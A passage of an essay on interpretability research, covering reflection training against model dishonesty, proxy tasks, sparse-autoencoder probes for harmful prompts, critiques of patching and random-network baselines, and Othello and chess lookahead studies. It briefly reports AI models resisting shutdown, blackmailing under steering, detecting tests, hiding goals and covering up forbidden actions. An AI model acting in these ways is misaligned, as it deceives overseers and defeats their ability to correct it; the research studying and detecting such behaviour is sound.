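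The other prediction was that if silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech, teaching a model what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when it isn't. Gurnee and colleagues took ten thousand unfinished tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that drew on Anthropic's written principles. They then tested it without the question. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a set of cases in which an agent had invented a software bug, and from 0.38 to 0.05 on a second set about hidden instructions to deceive users.

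The follow-up is better evidence than the improvement itself, because someone who had never heard of the J-space might have guessed that a model trained to write about honesty would become more honest. When the researchers removed 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth", the first score went back up to 0.22, while the same removal left the untrained model at 0.25. On the second set, the removal undid only part of the gain and also made the untrained model worse.

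Other people have begun to check and improve the work. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) reported in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some text positions had corrupted the original lens's average, and they released a version that finds intermediate steps more reliably.

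The J-space also complicates the case for neurons. The model's MLPs amplified J-lens directions by up to about ten times as much as random directions, but amplified the output directions of single neurons no more than random ones. Each neuron could still have a clear function even if the network passes information in combinations of neurons, and Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens to read what their neurons contribute. But two of the best recent examples for this view so far support different answers about which parts of a network are the natural ones to study.

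Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge the most important limitation for the first test, which is that they have no way to predict whether an arbitrary new task will need the J-space. They can only show after the fact that the model can continue the Spanish passage without it but can't answer the spider question.

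## The view that usefulness is the right test

Researchers who judge interpretability by its usefulness ask what someone can do with neurons or the J-space, and don't need to settle which are the natural parts of a network. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for this approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and explained why their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Progress towards that goal, including their own, had disappointed them. They want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, to go well for humanity, and they want their work to be useful within about ten years.

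Proponents of this view worry mainly that interpretability researchers may deceive themselves. Researchers like sophisticated methods, and an explanation can satisfy the person who found it without being true or important. Because there is no known correct explanation of a network to compare it with, proponents want an outside check on whether the work is making progress.

### North Stars and proxy tasks

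Nanda and colleagues call the first part of this check a North Star, an intermediate goal that would leave people better prepared for AGI. One example is identifying hidden goals in powerful future systems. Those systems don't exist yet, so researchers also need a proxy task that they can attempt on today's models, that has an objective result, and that tracks progress towards the North Star. For hidden goals, one team can train a model to have a secret goal and challenge a second team to find it.

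A proxy task is good if success at it would change your mind about how close you are to the ultimate goal. Reconstruction error, the usual score for an SAE, fails this test. Zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and nobody knows how low the error must be for an SAE to be useful.

The essay also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, steering and probing, and turning to complicated ones only when these fail. For example, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and reworded the prompt, and so found out why the model sometimes resisted being shut down. Nanda and colleagues no longer think that looking inside a network is inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour. They would still welcome a very complicated method if it worked best on an important task, but they think ambitious work, even full reverse-engineering,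 should be held to the same standard of what it achieves on tasks.

The team aims for about two weeks of free exploration, after which the researchers should look for a task that tests what they think they have found. The test should involve more than interpretability concepts. For example, "This SAE feature has causal effects and seems to represent suspicion of being tested" is weaker evidence than "steering with this vector makes the model blackmail people more often".

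The task can also be a falsifiable prediction, as in one project that the team supervised. Researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two models mostly predicted the same next token. Their predictions differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued fairly well by itself. They suspected that reasoning training had mainly taught the model *when* to backtrack. To test this, they built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model only signalled when to backtrack. A steering vector then made the base model backtrack at those points. The hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. If the training had mostly taught new mathematical skills,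 the hybrid should have recovered much less.

This is both a risky prediction and a proxy task, but the two standards are not quite the same, because Nanda and colleagues let researchers choose the task after they have had the insight. Someone who tries ten tasks and reports only the one that worked has the same problem as someone who does the same with fifteen analyses.

Nanda and colleagues supervised another project that found SAE features that seemed to be active only for people and things the model knew facts about, or only for those it didn't. Steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unknown names, or answer "I don't know" to simple questions. They acknowledge that many steering vectors would disrupt the phrase "I don't know", so the effect alone would prove little. They think it counts as evidence because the search that found the features did not refer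 to refusing to answer. This makes the result use-novel in Worrall's terms.

### A prediction about sparse autoencoders that failed

The team's experience with SAEs did much to persuade them of this view. They spent much of 2024 developing SAE designs that reproduced activations more accurately with the same number of active features. In hindsight, they thought they had learned little about whether SAEs were useful, and that they would have moved faster with proxy tasks.

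The team predicted that a probe limited to a few SAE features might generalise better to unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, though they didn't expect it to perform better on familiar data. An ordinary probe can use every number in an activation vector, including numbers that reflect accidental patterns in the training examples. A probe that can use only a few features, each supposedly representing a meaningful concept, should have less opportunity to learn those patterns.

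In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results of such a test on Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller open-weight models. The probes had to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into breaking its rules, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some alarming prompts innocuous, for instance by asking the model only to count the words.

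The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 examples from different collections, with two new jailbreaks and new harmless versions, such as a request for synonyms. A probe that had only learned to detect violent words or one style of jailbreak would do badly on it.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts, 1.0 on new prompts of the same kind, and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. An SAE probe with about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did worse than the ordinary probe on the unfamiliar set. The gap was fairly small, but the team had hoped SAE probes would do better than ordinary ones on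 that set.

The SAEs had learned from ordinary text, so perhaps they lacked features for chatbot conversations. Smith and colleagues trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap. They also trained ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Using the reconstruction lowered AUROC by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded some information that mattered mainly when the data changed.

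The comparison was somewhat unfair to SAEs. While preparing the data, the researchers noticed that a feature for question marks was very good at telling the two collections apart, because all the questions were in the harmless one. They removed this and other accidental clues, which helped the ordinary probe too. The ordinary probe then did so well that no method could have beaten it by much, although an SAE could have matched it.

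Smith and colleagues also became less sure that the prediction followed from the theory. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might do worse. Or their SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts, or represented the accidental clues as neatly as the real ones. The failure is therefore stronger evidence about the usefulness of SAEs for this job than about whether their features are real.

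Others found much the same, which matters because one failure on one task wouldn't justify abandoning a method. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) tested SAE probes where good concepts ought to help most, including when training examples were scarce, when many labels were wrong and when the test data came from a different source. The SAE probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but combining the two did not consistently beat ordinary methods alone.

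*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the team, which had wanted SAEs to win, was repeatedly misled by promising results. Each time, the improvement disappeared once they worked hard on a rival method. This is unusually direct evidence for Nanda's point about self-deception, because the team caught themselves doing it several times in one project.

Smith and colleagues cite an exception, a study in which SAE probes had a slight advantage at detecting misuse of biology. Nanda and colleagues cite another, in which SAE probes seemed better at detecting personal information, though not on English text alone. But when Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from detecting that it was being tested, SAE features did no better than a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

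### What SAEs are still good for

Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with ordinary probes alone. They and Nanda's team still recommend SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as the features for known and unknown names. Kantamneni and Engels found another example in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. So many of the official labels were wrong that a single SAE feature was about as accurate as the labels.

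Even here the SAE may be convenient but not necessary. Kantamneni and Engels could also find accidental clues by training an ordinary probe and reading the passages that activated it most strongly. That takes much less work than training an SAE, although an existing SAE may be quicker to use.

Later work has strengthened the case against reconstruction error as a measure of progress. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. SAEs may do better on real activations, but the result shows that a fairly good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

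Researchers are still developing SAEs. In Anthropic's June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) presented turn-averaged SAEs, a version designed for whole turns of a conversation. Smith and colleagues had hoped for new designs that addressed known weaknesses. They never argued that everyone should stop working on SAEs, but they thought the field had invested too much in them because it expected them to transform everything else.

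### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team had probably done more than any other to promote breaking networks into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that this was no longer its main focus. The team had aimed to understand networks fully by describing their parts and how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards work it expected to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they don't put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but at several levels of detail.

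One reason is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also pointed to incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the model had been "thinking". The team also wants to anticipate how Anthropic's training will affect the alignment of future models.

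The first reason complicates the advice to try simple methods first. Reading Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning was enough, but if models' reasoning becomes less informative, internal methods could start to beat black-box baselines without improving. A comparison made in 2025 may therefore not hold in 2027.

Anthropic's researchers, who have the most experience of the old agenda and the best access to large models, have decided that other work is a better use of their time. Lindsey's reasons are mainly about what safety work needs. The decision doesn't show that full understanding is impossible, or that the new work will succeed.

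Lindsey had already differed from the DeepMind team on how to choose projects. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Lindsey's group starts with an interesting question and tries everything it can think of until it understands the answer. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help along the way. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character a chatbot plays. The researchers explored for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. They asked only afterward whether keeping the model at the Assistant end of that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. They might have found nothing if they had started by looking for a proxy task.

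Nanda and colleagues admire this work but don't think most people should copy it. Lindsey's team is often among the first to look inside a new model, where there is plenty to discover, and its members have unusually good judgement about what to pursue. Few other researchers have the same access, and people are bad at telling whether their own judgement is as good.

### Objections

Proxy tasks can be gamed. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that detects only explicit thoughts like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test full of such cases and miss any real strategic deception. They also admit a weakness in the best-known hidden-goal exercise. The teams had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to a clever search for them. Their remedy is to keep trying to break the task and replace it when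 it stops tracking the North Star. Deciding when to do so requires some of the personal judgement that the task was meant to limit. Still, a team that fails a fixed task has a failure to explain, which it would not have if it judged its circuits only by how appealing they looked.

Another objection is that usefulness doesn't require understanding, as the homework service's probe illustrated. Nanda and colleagues agree, and say that the Sonnet 4.5 steering used a model's internals for control and wasn't really interpretability. Their scope now includes anything that either works with internals or aims at understanding. That may be a sensible way to run a safety team, but the team could then succeed completely without showing that anyone understands neural networks.

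Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks understanding deserves more weight than this view gives it. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Gao argued that knowing the mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on in a model, and that researchers have been finding simpler circuits that match the network's behaviour more faithfully. A commenter on the essay doubted that full understanding was possible even in principle, arguing that the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human mind could hold it all.

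Basic science can also take a long time to become useful. In a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researcher Richard Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from more incremental work. Nanda and colleagues accept that Ngo might be right about the biggest discoveries, and their team disagrees about how much undirected research to do. They want some of the field to keep doing it, but suspect that too many people already do because they enjoy it.

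Newton and Darwin are a biased sample, since people whose curiosity led nowhere are mostly forgotten. Even so, requiring practical results within ten years would exclude some excellent science. Ngo's argument is a good reason to excuse basic research for having no applications yet, but a weaker reason to excuse it for making no successful predictions. Halley's prediction of the comet's return had little practical use, but it was a demanding test of Newton's theory.

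## The view that many explanations are fitted after the fact

Some critics doubt that interpretability researchers often test their explanations as rigorously as Halley tested his. They think researchers typically find an intervention that works, or a feature that looks meaningful, and then supply an explanation that nothing in the experiment could have refuted. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which standard methods gave convincing results for the wrong reasons, or gave much the same results on networks that had learned nothing.

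### The original complaint

Critics have made this complaint since the field took its present form. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers relied too much on intuition and attractive pictures, and too rarely stated falsifiable hypotheses.

Their main example was the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. A map that highlights a cat's ears seems to explain why the network answered "cat". But in 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that replacing a network's weights with random ones barely changed the maps that many saliency methods produced. The maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using the network. They were still convincing because people find outlines meaningful.

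Leavitt and Morcos had similar doubts about individual neurons. In a well-known example, Radford and colleagues had found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest removed it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on neurons that respond mainly to one class of input. The resulting networks had few such neurons, and some performed better.

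Leavitt and Morcos also showed how to turn a vague claim into a testable one. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks work" can't be tested, because nobody has said what "foundation" means. "If selective neurons matter, we should find some" is testable, but finding them proves little. A much stronger hypothesis is that removing neurons that respond to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. Leavitt and Morcos wanted a rival prediction as well, here that removing a direction for curves, spread over many neurons, will do more damage than removing single neurons.

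Mechanistic researchers can reply that they now routinely run such experiments. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) agrees that causal and mechanistic work comes closer to what Leavitt and Morcos asked for, but rates the hypotheses in that work as only weakly to moderately falsifiable. Researchers still lack stable units to intervene on, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for failure.

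### Directions the model doesn't normally use

An intervention can produce the predicted answer and still mislead. In activation patching, researchers often copy activations from another run along only one direction, leaving the rest unchanged. They can find this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that patching changes the answer in the intended way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can work through a pathway that is normally dormant.

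They illustrated this with a tiny network. It turns an input *x* into three internal numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third

The output always equals the input. The first number varies but has no effect on the output, the second would affect it if it were not always zero, and the third alone determines it.

Suppose the input is 1, so the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1). A researcher patches in activations from a run with input 5, which are (5, 0, 5), along a direction that combines the first two numbers equally. Because the runs differ by 4 in the first number, the patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, but the signal normally travels through the third number, which the patch didn't change.

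In real networks, researchers have many dimensions in which to fit an explanation after the fact. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them into 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the larger space have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the Mary-and-John task that Mahale later used. They found a direction for the order of the two names in the layer 8 MLP, although earlier research had found that this MLP contributed very little to the task.

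Patching the direction reduced the log-odds of the correct name by 46.7% on average. The researchers then removed the part of the direction that has no effect on later layers. They expected this to make little difference if the direction genuinely carried the information, but the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the correct name. They could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

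The same thing happened with facts. A patch could make the larger GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the ineffective part of the direction eliminated the effect. This may explain why other researchers could edit facts in layers where, according to separate tests, the model didn't store them.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped to develop DAS, accepted the geometry but rejected the word "illusion". They pointed out that even the third number in the tiny network would fail the test, because removing the ineffective part of its direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They also thought that the name experiment had found nothing worth explaining, since the patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with about 85% in their own DAS studies. In the facts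 experiment, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may only have been fitted to produce one answer.

These are good objections to the test and to the facts experiment, but they don't explain why patching the whole MLP had the opposite effect, or why random weights worked. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP could contain two real signals that cancel out, but they consider this unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP between two components that pass a signal along should contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if the model used them all.

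In November, Tanyel and Ayvaz returned to the dispute with a more general argument in *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026). If a set of activations is split into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole set. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts together push the answer in the opposite direction. Training that rewards the largest possible effect will tend to select such parts, whether or not the model processes them separately.

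In one example, when Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, patching a single DAS direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the relevant words in the review. Tanyel and Ayvaz then changed only the training objective, to match the effect of actually changing the input. Most of the excess disappeared, and they found the same pattern across fourteen models. On CausalGym, a benchmark for these methods, DAS typically scores two to three times as high as patching everything. CausalGym's developers had taken high scores as a sign that DAS was the best method for finding causally important features.

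DAS can also find directions that a model does use. Makelov and colleagues applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and patching the direction they found for name order changed the answer 74.8% of the time. Removing the part that the relevant attention heads can't read reduced the direction's effect only from 140.7% to 127.5%. The direction also closely resembled one they had calculated without DAS from what those heads respond to. Patching the whole residual stream at that point had a smaller effect, 123.6%, so the training may have somewhat exaggerated the direction's importance. Even so, the extra controls make this result much more credible than the one from the MLP.

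### What a probe reads and what steering changes

The MLP experiment also shows how a probe can mislead. Patching the ineffective part of the direction alone changed nothing, but that part distinguished the two orders of names better than the effective part did, so a probe could have read the order from it quite well.

Joshi and colleagues cite work in which a probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change behaviour. A layer's activations may predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request only because an earlier layer detected something else, such as violent words, that affects both these activations and the refusal.

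Explanations of neurons have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, who tested descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They found that a neuron could track a concept closely but have little or no effect when the model used that concept in a task.

The homework service's probe was useful whatever it detected, so a defender can limit the claim to its usefulness. That usefulness doesn't establish that the probe's direction is the model's representation of doubt, or that removing it will make the model overconfident.

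### Plausible features in random networks

SAEs raise a different worry, because researchers judge them partly by whether people or language models can describe their features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether scores of this kind depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to about 7 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of a similar size.

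They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature after reading passages that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in passages activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider for the smallest models.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random weights preserve or even amplify structure already present in text. Each token enters the model as its own vector. Random layers scramble the vector, but in much the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for "Tuesday" and a language model can describe it accurately. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. This removed the consistency, and the scores fell almost to chance.

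The features did differ in the variety of tokens they responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In random models, they mostly continued to respond to one token or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score doesn't show that SAEs have found anything the model learned, not that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. An earlier study of networks trained on chess games found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones, so SAEs can pass this kind of control.

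The result affects how much credit newer work deserves. Tigges and colleagues' 95% detection score was of this general kind. Their simulation test is less open to this doubt because it depended on the model's ability to predict text, which a random network lacks.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found apparent activity in its brain. A scan measures so many places that some will pass a statistical test by chance, as in Mayo's search through 20 factors. When Bennett's team corrected for the number of tests, the activity disappeared.

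Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this experiment. Their equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights. If a method finds a convincing explanation in such a network, an equally convincing one in a trained network is weak evidence that the trained network learned what the explanation describes. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) summarise the paper as arguing that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty, and test it against explicit alternatives.

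Running a method on random networks therefore gives a rough estimate of *p* in the earlier arithmetic. If the method finds a good circuit in seven out of ten random networks, finding one in eight out of ten trained networks is not very impressive. The saliency maps and the direction in the random MLP would both have failed this comparison.

The analogy is limited because a random network still transforms its input, while a dead salmon's brain does nothing in response to photographs. Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE may describe this simple computation correctly. A feature for "Tuesday" in a random network might be real, and the mistake would be to attribute it to training. A random network is also a fairly weak baseline for claims about *how* a trained model does something. It can't answer the question about Dallas, so doing better than this baseline wouldn't show which steps the trained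 model uses to reach "Austin".

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even when a network has learned its task perfectly, the evidence may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or checking separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

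Méloux and colleagues first tried every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, and found 85 that gave perfect answers on their own. On average, each circuit allowed 536 consistent interpretations of what its neurons computed, for a total of more than 45,000. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that behaved like the steps of each. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms, and these matches also passed intervention tests.

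No network had only one circuit interpretation, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five.

Defenders can fairly object that these networks are tiny and that their task has only four basic inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, though it didn't fall noticeably further beyond four tasks. The circuit test was also lenient, since a circuit only had to work by itself. Requiring proof that the full network relies on the circuit would presumably eliminate many candidates. But a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but they want anyone who thinks so to show why the problem would disappear.

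Another reply is that having several explanations may be harmless. Physicists can describe a planet's motion with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network are equally good for predicting and controlling it, an engineer can use either. This is a good answer if the test is practical usefulness. It is less reassuring if the explanations match on every input anyone has tried but differ on what would happen if someone removed a neuron or trained the model further. At least one of them must then be wrong, and an engineer who relies on it will eventually make a mistake.

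Leask and colleagues found that about a third of the features in a large sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data, so it is hard to regard either list as the definitive set of the model's features. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared directly. Readers of either original paper would have had little reason to suspect this.

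### An audit of causal claims

If several mechanisms can produce the same result, researchers need to say what they are assuming when they choose one. In an audit published in May 2026, Lin and Liu checked whether ten well-known papers on circuits, SAEs, probes and related methods do this. One person coded each paper for the kind of causal claim in its abstract, whether it stated the assumptions behind that claim, whether it included a test that could have refuted the claim, and whether it treated a good score on a metric as proof of a mechanism.

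None of the ten papers had a section on its assumptions, though six discussed some of them. The other four stated none. By Lin and Liu's criteria, three papers included a partial test of falsifiability and none included a full one. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim without further argument, and three did so with caveats. The remaining two, including the paper by Makelov and colleagues, were about how such scores can mislead.

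Lin and Liu then had two people independently code thirty papers. Again, none had a section on assumptions. Between 19 and 26 treated a good score as proof, depending on how the auditors resolved disagreements.

The larger audit provides limited information because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether the paper has a section on assumptions. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on whether a paper had disclosed any assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the ten original papers deliberately, so these can't show how common the problem is either. Lin and Liu want to adapt the economics convention of giving assumptions their own section, but a paper can discuss its assumptions well without one. The most useful finding is probably that four of the ten prominent papers stated no assumptions anywhere in the main text.

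### Who found the errors

Defenders also point out, with some justification, that the field discovered most of these problems itself. Joshi and colleagues say so in their criticism of it. Nanda helped write the paper on dormant pathways, and its later conference version was co-written by Atticus Geiger, who signed the reply defending DAS. People who only wanted to protect their explanations would be unlikely to publish such problems.

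The criticism may have changed what researchers do. In Lin and Liu's larger audit, all six papers on SAEs treated a good score as proof of a mechanism under the stricter way of counting, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu think the published warnings about patching made its users more careful. The numbers are tiny and come from abstracts, but they are consistent with that explanation.

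Self-correction is less reassuring for anyone relying on a recent result. Researchers usually find a flaw in a method after others have published conclusions based on it, and nobody automatically repeats those experiments. Leavitt and Morcos noticed this pattern with saliency maps, where some researchers found flaws and designed better methods, and others then found serious flaws in those. They saw it as evidence of how much science depends on replication. An explanation that has passed only its authors' own checks may therefore have been tested very little.

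## Were lookahead and planning in game-playing networks predicted?

Planning is easier to define in board games than in text, where researchers must first decide what a plan would look like. The rules of chess fix which moves are legal, and a chess engine can work out the best continuation, so researchers can check whether a network's activations contain it. They have studied networks that play Othello, chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The Othello experiments test only whether a network represents the current board, which is simpler than planning, but they include the clearest advance prediction of the three.

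### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change discs far away. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

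They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum, got at least 20% of tiles wrong, compared with about 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, got 1.7% wrong. To check whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one tile. The model's predictions then averaged 0.12 errors against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. They concluded that the representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way".

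This threatened the field's basic assumption that networks represent features as directions, which a linear probe should be able to read. In March 2023, Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that a truly nonlinear board representation would have overturned many of his beliefs about networks and made reverse-engineering look much less promising. Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing extra computation on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the model had learned a nonlinear one. Nanda heard about this exchange later and understood that Olah had registered the prediction in advance.

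Olah had not predicted what the linear features would be. Nanda came across them while studying a single neuron, which responded to white on D1 and black on E2 on one player's turns, and to the opposite colours on the other player's turns. This suggested that the model represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"). Nanda then trained new linear probes to classify discs this way, and they worked.

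A little algebra shows why the original linear probes failed. Let *s* be 1 if a disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "theirs", and let *t* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when *s* and *t* are equal. A linear probe that can read both numbers computes

*as* + *bt* + *c*

and needs a positive result when they are equal and a negative one when they differ. The two cases in which they are equal give *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*. These add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be positive. The two cases in which they differ also add up to 2*c*, so *c* must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can, and Nanda suspected that Li's had learned to do so.

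Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea more systematically, and their results contradicted what Wattenberg had expected. Linear probes reached 75% accuracy for black and white and 99.6% for "mine" and "theirs". Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

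This result does well on the four questions. Olah's prediction went against the published evidence. If it had been false, such simple directions would have been very unlikely to both reveal the board and control the model's moves. Other researchers have confirmed the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a linear board representation that influences the next move at certain layers, and Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, found that seven language models learned the board's layout from sequences of moves. The result had no direct practical use, since a short program can reconstruct the board from the moves.

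The prediction was in one respect safer than it looks, because it said that *some* linear representation existed. If "mine" and "theirs" had failed, its defenders could have tried other labels. Nanda and colleagues admit that what counts as linear can depend on what people call the feature. For example, a neuron that stores the square of a distance represents the squared distance linearly but the distance itself nonlinearly.

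They also made a prediction that failed. If the model works out legal moves from its representation of the board, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves often appeared first. Editing the board representation still changed the model's late-game predictions, so they suggested that the model has several circuits, including a simpler one for nearly full boards. This explanation may well be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result.

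### Chess

A network that represents the current board can still choose moves without working out what will happen next. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for lookahead in Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out continuations. The researchers removed the search and studied only the policy network, which takes in a position and gives each legal move a probability, so any lookahead had to happen inside the network.

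The policy network treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a sentence. At the end, it scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents *future* moves in the activations on the squares those moves involve. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If the guess was right, the activations on h4 should already affect the network's choice of the knight move.

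They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they added, removed or moved one piece so that the winning move no longer worked, choosing changes that barely affected the weaker network's output. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move (counting both players' moves) reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

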